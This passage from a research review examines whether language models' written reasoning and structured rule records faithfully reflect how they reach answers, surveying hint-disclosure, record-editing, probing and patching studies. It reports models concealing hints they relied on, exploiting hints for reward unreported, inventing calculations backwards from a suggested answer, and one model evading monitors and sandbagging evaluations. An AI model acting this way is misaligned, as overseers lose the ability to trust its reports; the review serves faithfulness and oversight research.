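In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the predicate test on twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, the model wrote an intermediate record, from which the answer follows by a fixed calculation. The task closest to applying a legal rule was grading chemistry answers. The model marked six to eight weighted statements about a student's answer as true or false, then calculated the score. The researchers then changed the record, returned it with the original input and asked for the answer again. Some edits put a mistake into a correct record, and others corrected a wrong one.

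The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the record, averaged over the twelve models from the published scores.

| Task | Record | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True/false rubric | 63 | 58 |
| Checking a claim | Answers to yes/no sub-questions | 70 | 55 |
| Checking a statement against a table | Database query | 29 | 48 |
| Predicting a program's output | Trace of each step | 46 | 30 |

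Somov and colleagues emphasise a different comparison. They take the share of answers that agreed before the edit and subtract the share that agreed both before and after it, and they report an average gap of about 18 to 23 points on three of the tasks. That gap cannot be negative, and ordinary calculation errors widen it. Comparing the two columns directly is fairer, and it makes the loss on grading look small.

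For strong models, the edit's effect varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The largest model, Qwen3 235B, agreed with the grading rubric 83% of the time both before and after the edit. When it predicted a program's output, its agreement fell from 74% to 17%. The model apparently worked out the output from the code and ignored the edited trace. A score is hard to guess without going through the rubric. Models therefore seem to rely on their record when they have no easier way to reach the answer. Hearsay items offer an easier way, since a strong model can get most of them right without seeing the rule.

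The models were more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that fixed a mistake. This is a bad sign for a reviewer who corrects a predicate and expects the verdict to change. However, the researchers could make corrections only where the model had made a mistake, and those items may have been harder.

Telling the models that someone might have edited the record, and that the record took priority, had mixed effects. With the strongest wording, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that agreed both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on checking claims. Handing the calculation to a program worked much better and in most cases cut the gap to less than three points. This supports using a solver for the last step, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the values for the reasons it gave. The Qwen models ran with their reasoning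 mode off, and the study included no Claude or GPT models, so stronger systems may behave differently.

### Hints that models do not report

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct outcomes raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

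*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six categories of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, and the models switched their answers 10,276 times in the five categories that added text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and parameter count explained little of the difference.

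A second method first searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other models. The table shows, for each method, the percentage of switched answers in which the model disclosed the hint.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
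| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap for the professor hint is 43 points. A keyword search counts any mention as disclosure, but a model might mention the professor's opinion and then give other reasons for the same answer. Whether such a response passes depends on what the tester wants to know. Young compared the automatic judges only with each other, not with human labels, so neither column is a reliable standard.

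Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. The disclosure rate also varies with the type of hint. Young cites an experiment by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

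For someone who wants an explained verdict, where a hint is mentioned may matter more than the overall rate. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The reasons in a structured record are normally part of the final response, so they may omit something that appears in the earlier reasoning. Young calls this gap suppression, which may be too strong, because the prompt asked the models to select an answer, and a response of little more than a letter has no room for the hint. A hearsay version of the test should ask for a full explanation and check both the reasoning and the final response.

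### Judging faithfulness by reading

Testing every answer with altered cases takes many runs, so recognising an unfaithful explanation just by reading it would save time. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought for *FaithCoT-Bench* from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on logic, mathematics, general facts and biology. Two experts labelled each one faithful or unfaithful. They looked for signs that the model had justified an answer it had already chosen, and for steps that were missing, contradictory or irrelevant.

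| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, 23% of correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning, and 48% of wrong answers came with faithful reasoning. Correctness was therefore a poor guide to faithfulness. The paper says that nearly 40% of answers were wrong, had unfaithful reasoning, or both, but its own counts give 49%.

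The labels are less conclusive than they appear in the table. The experts could see only the text, so the labels mostly measure whether the written reasoning is coherent. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, but a model can carry out a step without writing it down. The invented model that reacts to police officers would write a complete argument about Martin's nod, and these experts would have no reason to mark it as unfaithful.

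This also affects the comparison of eleven automatic detectors. The best ones generally used another model to judge the whole chain of thought, with F1 scores of 42 to 79 depending on the subject and the model that wrote the reasoning. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed gave F1 scores of 15 to 67. A judge model relies on much the same signs in the text as the experts did, so it may agree with them without detecting what produced the answer.

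### When to call an apple red

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to rule application in *When to Call an Apple Red*. They had models state a rule and checked whether the models' answers obeyed it. The rule set a threshold for how much of an object must be a given colour before the object counts as that colour, so it had only one condition.

The researchers took 220 black-and-white outline drawings of objects and 25 of plain shapes and coloured between 0% and 100% of each. Some objects had their usual colour, such as a red ant, and others an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry. The shapes had no usual colour. Five models that accept images each stated a threshold, the percentage of an object that must be coloured for it to count as that colour, and said what colour the object in each image was. A model with a threshold of 50% follows its rule if it calls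 an apple that is 60% red "red" and one that is 30% red "white". The test needs no answer key, because each model's answers are compared with its own threshold.

The table shows how far each model departed from its rule. It gives the average difference, in percentage points, between how often the model named the colour and how often its threshold required it to.

| Model | Objects in their usual colour | Objects in an unusual colour | Shapes |
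|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 |

Nemitz and colleagues highlight that GPT-5 mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a usual colour. That seems to be the rate at the worst levels of coverage, since the average departure was 25 points. At its worst, Qwen3.5 9B obeyed its rule only about 20% of the time.

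In the failures, the models consistently named the colour when coverage was far below their threshold. With usual colours, all five did so for most objects once coverage reached 20%. All except Opus also named a colour for 15% to 25% of the objects that had none, but never did so for the shapes. An object's usual colour therefore influenced the answers although the stated rule did not include it, much as the police officer influences the invented hearsay model.

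Even Opus, the most faithful model, sometimes contradicted itself. Given an apple that was 10% red, it estimated that 15% to 25% was red, set a threshold of 30%, described the apple as mostly white, and then answered "red". When asked for the colour first, it answered "white" and afterwards gave a threshold of 75%. When it had to choose a threshold before seeing the apple, it chose 65% and applied it correctly.

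The thresholds also changed with the images. Qwen's rose from about 30% for uncoloured objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones, and the other models' thresholds changed in the same direction. This effect disappeared when the models stated their threshold before seeing an image. Anyone running this test on a legal rule should likewise have the model commit to a rule before it sees the cases, because otherwise it can fit the rule to each case.

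Nemitz and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they misjudged how much of the object was coloured, by asking for the percentage separately. GPT-5 mini and Opus gave nearly correct estimates, so poor estimates can't explain GPT-5 mini's failures. The other three overestimated, which would lead them to name the colour too early and may account for some of their failures. Overestimating wouldn't explain why they did worse on objects than on shapes, unless they also overestimated more for familiar objects. After the researchers adjusted for line detail in the drawings, four models followed their rules 25 to 32 points less often for objects in their usual colour than for shapes. For Opus, the gap was 5 points.

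The study also tested 173 people, who each judged 90 images and stated their threshold either beforehand or afterwards. Those asked beforehand gave an average threshold of 60% and those asked afterwards gave 52%, but their answers implied thresholds of about 33% and 26%. People followed their stated rule least often at around 50% coverage, where they did so only about 30% of the time, a lower rate than GPT-5 mini's lowest.

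Nemitz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people follow their rules and merely overestimate coverage, because people's answers agreed more than 80% of the time with the thresholds those answers implied. This is a lenient standard, since the thresholds come from the same answers, whereas Nemitz and colleagues judged the models against the thresholds the models stated. The earlier research they cite also found overestimates of only 10% to 20%, less than the gap of about 26 points in their own study.

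The stronger contrast with the models is that the kind of object made almost no difference to people, whose gap between objects and shapes was 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. People seem to have applied one badly calibrated standard to everything, while the models' standard depended on the kind of object.

The result applies only partly to written rules. The models were not told to apply their threshold when answering the question about colour, and "red" is a natural answer for an apple that somebody has started to colour in. An instruction to apply a given definition of hearsay is much clearer. Still, GPT-5 mini could state a rule, measure what the rule depended on, and then give an answer that broke the rule. So if a model recites the hearsay definition and describes the facts correctly, that is only weak evidence that it reached its verdict by applying the definition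 to the facts.

### The dispute over written reasoning

In the 2025 paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Fazl Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for communication and for monitoring models, but argue that it can't be relied on alone. They want further checks, including causal tests that connect the written steps to what happens inside the model. Much of the evidence for this view comes from hint experiments.

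Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that those experiments measure omission. A short text can't report everything in a large computation, so reasoning that leaves out a hint may still describe other steps accurately. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of switched answers. In one of several other tests on the same chains of thought, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. In those cases, the text had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

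Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or formatting. They interpret the increase in mentions of professor hints over repeated attempts as a sign that the explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

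That evidence is weaker than it looks. If a model mentions a hint in only 13% of its responses, its chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen is

1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89

A user normally sees one response. The test with dots is also limited, because it shows that the text affects the answer but not that the text gives the right reasons.

Their distinction between omission and falsehood is still worth keeping. An explanation of Martin's verdict might accurately report how the model judged each predicate but omit that a professor's opinion had swayed one of those judgments. If that opinion decided the verdict, the explanation omits the cause a judge would most need to know, and it would not be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, however accurate the rest of it was.

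Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a better defence of written reasoning in 2025. They argued that when a task is too hard for a model to do without intermediate text, the model has to do part of the computation in that text, which makes the text more informative to a monitor. Somov and colleagues' results fit this argument well, since the largest model followed the grading rubric but ignored an edited trace when it could compute the output from the code.

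In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in 18% of easy logic problems and 38% of hard ones. This appears to conflict with the earlier result, but both can be right. The labels are based on visible gaps and contradictions, which would become more common on hard problems even if the model depended on every word it wrote.

In rule application, the argument from difficulty most strongly supports explanations of long calculations, such as a tax bill that depends on a dozen connected rules. A strong model can usually answer a two-line hearsay item without writing anything first, so the argument gives little support to the model's explanation of that answer.

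Recent models may also need to write less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is related to faithfulness but distinct from it, and means how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The model's system card calls the change a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

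OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. It also found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This supports the argument from difficulty, but it doesn't reassure anyone relying on explanations of short rule applications, because those need little reasoning.

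Astra's design may make the problem worse in later models. It uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes a word. According to Fortune (2026), several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning. If models can do harder tasks without writing, fewer tasks will require them to reason in text.

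### Whether structured prompts help

Structured prompts make an explanation tidier, but it is unknown whether they also make it more faithful. This is because no published study appears to have compared the faithfulness of explanations from a structured rule prompt and a free chain of thought on the same items.

Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2023 that having a model split a question into sub-questions before answering made its reasoning more faithful. This result is somewhat encouraging for Chain of Logic and structured decomposition, which also divide a decision into smaller questions, but the study did not test written rules or predicates.

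Somov and colleagues found that training can make a model's answers agree with its record more often without making the record more faithful. They trained Qwen3 8B to prefer answers that followed an edited record. On checking claims, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and the share of answers that agreed with its own unedited record rose from 72% to 93%. But the share that agreed both before and after an edit went from 31% to 29%. A reviewer who read only the ordinary outputs would have seen a large improvement in the explanations. On grading, the same kind of training raised the share that agreed both before and after an edit from 52% to 73%, so training can improve agreement and faithfulness together.

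Structured reasoning is easier to test because a tester can change OutOfCourt from true to false in one place, whereas in a free chain of thought the same condition may appear in several sentences or not at all. A fair comparison therefore has to edit the case instead of the reasoning. The tester would take hearsay items, make some changes that matter under the rule and others that don't, and run every version with a free chain of thought, with Chain of Logic and with a list of predicates. The tester would then measure how often the verdict changes when it should, and how often the explanation identifies the fact that changed it. It would also be worth testing separate calls for each predicate, as in Mazza and Levi's system.

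## Examining the model's internal computation

Behavioural tests can show that changing the case or the record changes the verdict, but not how the model got from the text to the answer. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for evidence of whether it represents a predicate's value, such as that Martin nodded out of court, whether the verdict depends on that representation, and whether the model had reached the verdict "hearsay" before it wrote its first reason.

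### Probing and patching

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for that token, and the model uses them to compute the next token.

Probing means training a small classifier to read a value from activations. A tester could record a model's activations on several hundred hearsay items that lawyers have labelled, train a probe to separate out-of-court statements from testimony, and test it on new items. If the probe classifies the nod as out of court but the model wrote that it was not, the model's record may misreport what the model had represented. The tester could also check whether the verdict was settled early by training a second probe to predict it from activations recorded just before the model writes its first reason.

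A probe may detect information that the model never uses. The verdict probe, for example, might pick up features of the text that usually go with hearsay, even if the model has not yet reached an answer. Probes also overfit easily. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's reasoning would mention a misleading hint. Each activation contained more numbers than there were training examples, and every probe separated its training data perfectly. On new graduate-level science questions, the probes scored only 0.61 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even those scores are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same test questions.

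Another way to look for an early decision is to measure the model's uncertainty as it writes. In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stop after each piece of reasoning, feed in the final answer and calculate how uncertain the model is about each of its tokens. Low uncertainty after the first sentence suggests that the model had already settled on that answer, but it could also mean that the model was confident in a different answer at that point.

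In patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. In an example from Pres and colleagues, a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researcher copies in activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of" and sees whether the answer becomes "Italy". If it does, the copied activations carry information about the country, and the output depends on them.

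Patching gives better evidence than probing because it intervenes in the computation, but the results can be ambiguous. Activations that change a verdict might carry a predicate's value or just the word "hearsay". Mixing activations from two runs may also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

### One condition inside three models

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) designed a patching experiment that separates a condition from the answer it leads to. The models saw eight solved examples, then applied the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The researchers started with a prompt containing a number above 5, so the answer was "dog", and copied in activations from three other prompts, two of which swapped "dog" and "cat" in the rule.

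| Source of the copied activations | Answer in the source | New answer if the activations carry the condition | New answer if they carry the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number not above 5 | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Swapped rule, number above 5 | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Swapped rule, number not above 5 | Dog | Cat | Dog |

In Google's Gemma 3 4B, patches at layers 20 to 22 almost always gave the answers in the third column, and patches from layer 23 onwards gave those in the fourth. The model therefore seems to work out whether the condition holds before it selects the word. The researchers repeated the test with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B and in six languages. The results met a standard set in advance for 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, and narrowly missed it for the other. Further tests in English found a similar stage for other conditions, such as whether a word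 starts with a vowel.

The activations might carry the number itself instead of whether it is above 5. Thavarasa and Sukumar think this unlikely, because patching at the number's own position no longer had any effect by layer 20. They acknowledge that patching between rules with different thresholds would show which one the activations carry. For example, one could copy activations from a run with the number 6 and the rule "greater than 5" into a run with the rule "greater than 7". The model should then answer "dog" if the activations carry "true", and "cat" if they carry the number 6.

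The researchers also looked for a reusable component that turns "true" or "false" into an answer. They found a direction in the activations that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" on every new test item, but it switched between "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. If they had tested only the first pair, the direction would have looked like a general mechanism. Anyone who finds a direction that seems to represent ProvesTruth should test it on different cases and wordings.

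A failed patch is also hard to interpret. One experiment on Gemma 3 12B patched the attention heads, which move information between tokens, in the layers that produce the answer. Patching all of them together moved the output only 9% of the way towards the other answer, while patching ten selected heads moved it 58%.

This experiment is good evidence that small models can represent a condition and use it to choose an answer. But comparing a number with 5 is much easier than judging why a party offers a remark, and the models produced no explanations to compare with their computation.

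### Circuits for chains of rules

A circuit is a set of components in a model that together perform a task. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) found attention heads that locate the rule a question is about. Changing the information these heads use to find the rule affected the output more than making the same change to other heads.

Chen, Yan and Pan (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied four models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. They found that the models work in distinct phases and keep retrieving the facts as they go. The prompts were short and symbolic and needed only one or two steps, so it remains unclear whether the same phases occur with ordinary language, longer chains of reasoning or written intermediate steps.

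Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, examined written steps. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models a list of single-letter facts and a list of if-then rules. The models had to write every step in a fixed format that named the facts used, the rule applied and the new fact. The models were usually confident about each token except when choosing which fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply.

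The researchers changed a fact or rule in the prompt, then restored the original activations one attention head at a time to see which heads brought back the original choice. Heads that processed the facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers than those that produced the choices. In Llama, restoring one head's activations raised the probability of the original rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

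When the researchers disabled the heads they had linked to the three choices, about 3% of the total, the share of correct steps fell to nearly zero. Disabling the same number of heads at random reduced it much less. With the linked heads disabled, Phi-4 scored 29.2% on ProofWriter, a standard logic test with three possible answers, which is about what it would get by guessing. The models still wrote their steps in the required format, so correct formatting is not evidence that the underlying logic works.

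These heads do more than logic, however. Disabling all of them also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by substantially more than disabling randomly chosen heads did, although the paper's introduction calls the drop slight. Of these circuit studies, this one is the closest to structured prompting, but its facts were given as letters, so the model didn't have to extract them from prose. The study also didn't test whether the final answer depended on the steps the model had written.

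### Stepwise and skip-step reasoning

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, investigated that dependence by training small networks from scratch. They used transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and trained them to predict the next token in chains of this form:

a × b − c → d − c → o

Here d is the product of a and b, and o is the answer. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts. In the chain 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, the last step gives 96 because −1 is equivalent to 96.

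Let e₁ be the original expression and e₂ the written step. Let f(e₁) and g(e₂) be their correct values, and M(e₁, e₂) the answer the model gives when it has both in front of it. The two extreme modes are:

Stepwise reasoning: M(e₁, e₂) = g(e₂) for every e₁ and e₂

Skip-step reasoning: M(e₁, e₂) = f(e₁) for every e₁ and e₂

If a tester changes 18 to 30 in the written step, a stepwise model answers 30 − 19 = 11, while a skip-step model still answers 96. Without the edit, both models write the same correct chain, so a reader could not tell them apart. In the hearsay procedure, e₁ would be the description of Martin's nod and e₂ the list of predicate values. A skip-step model would answer "hearsay" whatever values the list contained.

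Wang and colleagues call reasoning perfectly faithful only if the model reasons stepwise and always writes the correct intermediate step. Their definition is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which allows mistakes.

The mode the networks learned depended mainly on errors in the training data. The researchers replaced some numbers in the original expressions and some values of d with random numbers, but always calculated the final answer from the uncorrupted chain. The table shows how three training runs ended.

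| Errors in the original expression | Errors in the written step | Final mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Skip-step |
| 10% | 10% | Mixed |
| 10% | 1% | Stepwise |

In the run that ended in skip-step reasoning, the network first learned to use the written step. This gave it about 90% accuracy, since one written step in ten was wrong. With more training, it used both the written step and the original expression, and its predictions became very uncertain when the two disagreed. It then switched to the original expression and reached about 99% accuracy.

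The networks learned stepwise reasoning when the data had no errors, even though either mode would have given perfect answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simpler calculations, since getting the answer takes one operation from the written step and two from the original expression. To test this, they added another operation to the original expression, and it then took more errors in the written step before the networks began to skip it. This result fits Emmons and colleagues' argument from difficulty.

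Another experiment is less convincing. It used chains such as (a − b) × c → d × c → o and treated c = 0 as one of several shortcuts, because the answer is then 0 regardless of the other numbers. The paper concludes that networks rely less on the written step when a shortcut is available. But when c is 0, a model that followed every step perfectly would also answer 0 after any change to d, so changing d can't show whether the model used the written step or the shortcut.

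The paper suggests that prolonged training on written reasoning may make a model's written reasoning less faithful. The same could happen with legal explanations if the training texts contain many correct verdicts with faulty reasons, because a model would then do better by judging the case directly. This is speculative because most of the networks had three layers, they learned only arithmetic, and the study did not include reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to train reasoning models.

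### Tracing a commercial model

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study tracing the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model and used it to trace which features contributed to the next word. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it found the answer, Haiku instead described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

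In a case closer to rule application, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by five, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. The trace showed that it worked backwards from the suggested answer to get a cosine of 0.8, then presented that value as its own calculation. A hint test could have shown that the suggestion changed the answer, but the trace also showed how the suggestion produced the written step.

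This case also shows a limit of the stepwise test. If the model then multiplied its invented 0.8 by five, its last step would count as stepwise, even though the explanation as a whole was unfaithful. A model judging hearsay would also pass if it filled in its predicate values to match a verdict, so checking the explanation also requires finding out where the values came from.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples were short, and their approximation of the model may compute some things differently from the original.

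### Attempts to raise faithfulness

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to encourage a particular behaviour as the model writes. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues built steering vectors mainly from the difference between activations in responses that mentioned a misleading hint and those in responses that did not. They tested the vectors on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B.

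Steering reliably increased mentions of the hint only in Gemma 3 12B, and the size of the increase depended on the questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the share of responses that mentioned the hint rose from 62% to 89%. Among responses that gave the hinted answer, the share that left out the hint fell from 31% to 5%. On graduate-level science questions, mentions rose only from 47% to 54%, and the share that left out the hint fell from 48% to 42%. The model chose the hinted answer about as often as before, so following hints more often does not explain the extra mentions.

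A steering vector built from one type of hint or set of questions worked about as well on another as a vector made specifically for that type or set. Even a vector based on a general resolution to consider the hints in a problem had a similar effect. But steering lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by up to seven points and made slightly more responses repetitive or incoherent.

The study also counted any mention of the hint as faithful, even when the hint may not have affected the answer. But an explanation that attributes the answer to a professor's opinion is also unfaithful if the model did not follow that opinion. GPT-5 nano alone judged whether each response mentioned the hint, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

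Training could reward faithfulness more directly. Pres and colleagues propose changing the factor given as decisive in a model's explanation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. For example, if a model labels the nod hearsay and gives as its reason that the nod happened out of court, the training program could move the nod to the witness stand and run the case again. The score would be 0 if the model's behaviour was consistent with its explanation and −1 if it was not.

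Pres and colleagues report no experiments on this proposal. A model could avoid contradictions by giving uninformative answers, so they recommend combining the proposed training with ordinary training for useful answers. They also cite a finding that consistency training can strengthen a model's tendency to agree with users.

A simpler method, training a model to report when a cue has influenced it, has worked in an experiment. In 2025 Miles Turpin and colleagues trained a model this way, then gave it reinforcement learning that rewarded exploiting cues. Afterwards, 6% of its responses exploited a cue without reporting it, compared with 88% for a model without the earlier training. The method addresses only explanations that leave out a cue.

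Lv and colleagues reward internal signals as well as correct answers. Their method favours final activations that lie in a familiar region of a learned map and penalises uncertainty that stays flat, jumps or oscillates as the model reasons. Penalising flat uncertainty could discourage a model from settling on an answer before it writes. But they say they are targeting "observable" faithfulness, meaning reasoning that is valid, based on the evidence and consistent with the answer. That is closer to validity than to Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness.

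### The gap between these studies and the hearsay procedure

None of these studies traced from start to finish how a large current model internally applies a structured rule, such as the hearsay procedure. For Martin's nod, such a trace would have to show how the model identified the nod as a statement, how it arrived at each predicate value, and whether those values produced the verdict. It would also have to rule out that the mention of the officer influenced the answer without going through those values.

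Outside researchers cannot patch proprietary models, and Thavarasa and Sukumar say they don't know whether their findings hold for the most advanced systems. The rule itself also makes patching difficult, because patching works best with two prompts that differ only in the feature under study, and it is hard to change the purpose of a piece of evidence without changing much else.

Arthur's remark offers one such pair. The remark is the same in both versions, but ProvesTruth is false if the disputed issue is whether Arthur knew English and true if it is whether Mary robbed the bank. A researcher with a large open model could copy activations from one version into the other just before the model writes its value for ProvesTruth. If the written value changed but the verdict did not, the model would be getting its verdict from somewhere other than its stated predicates.
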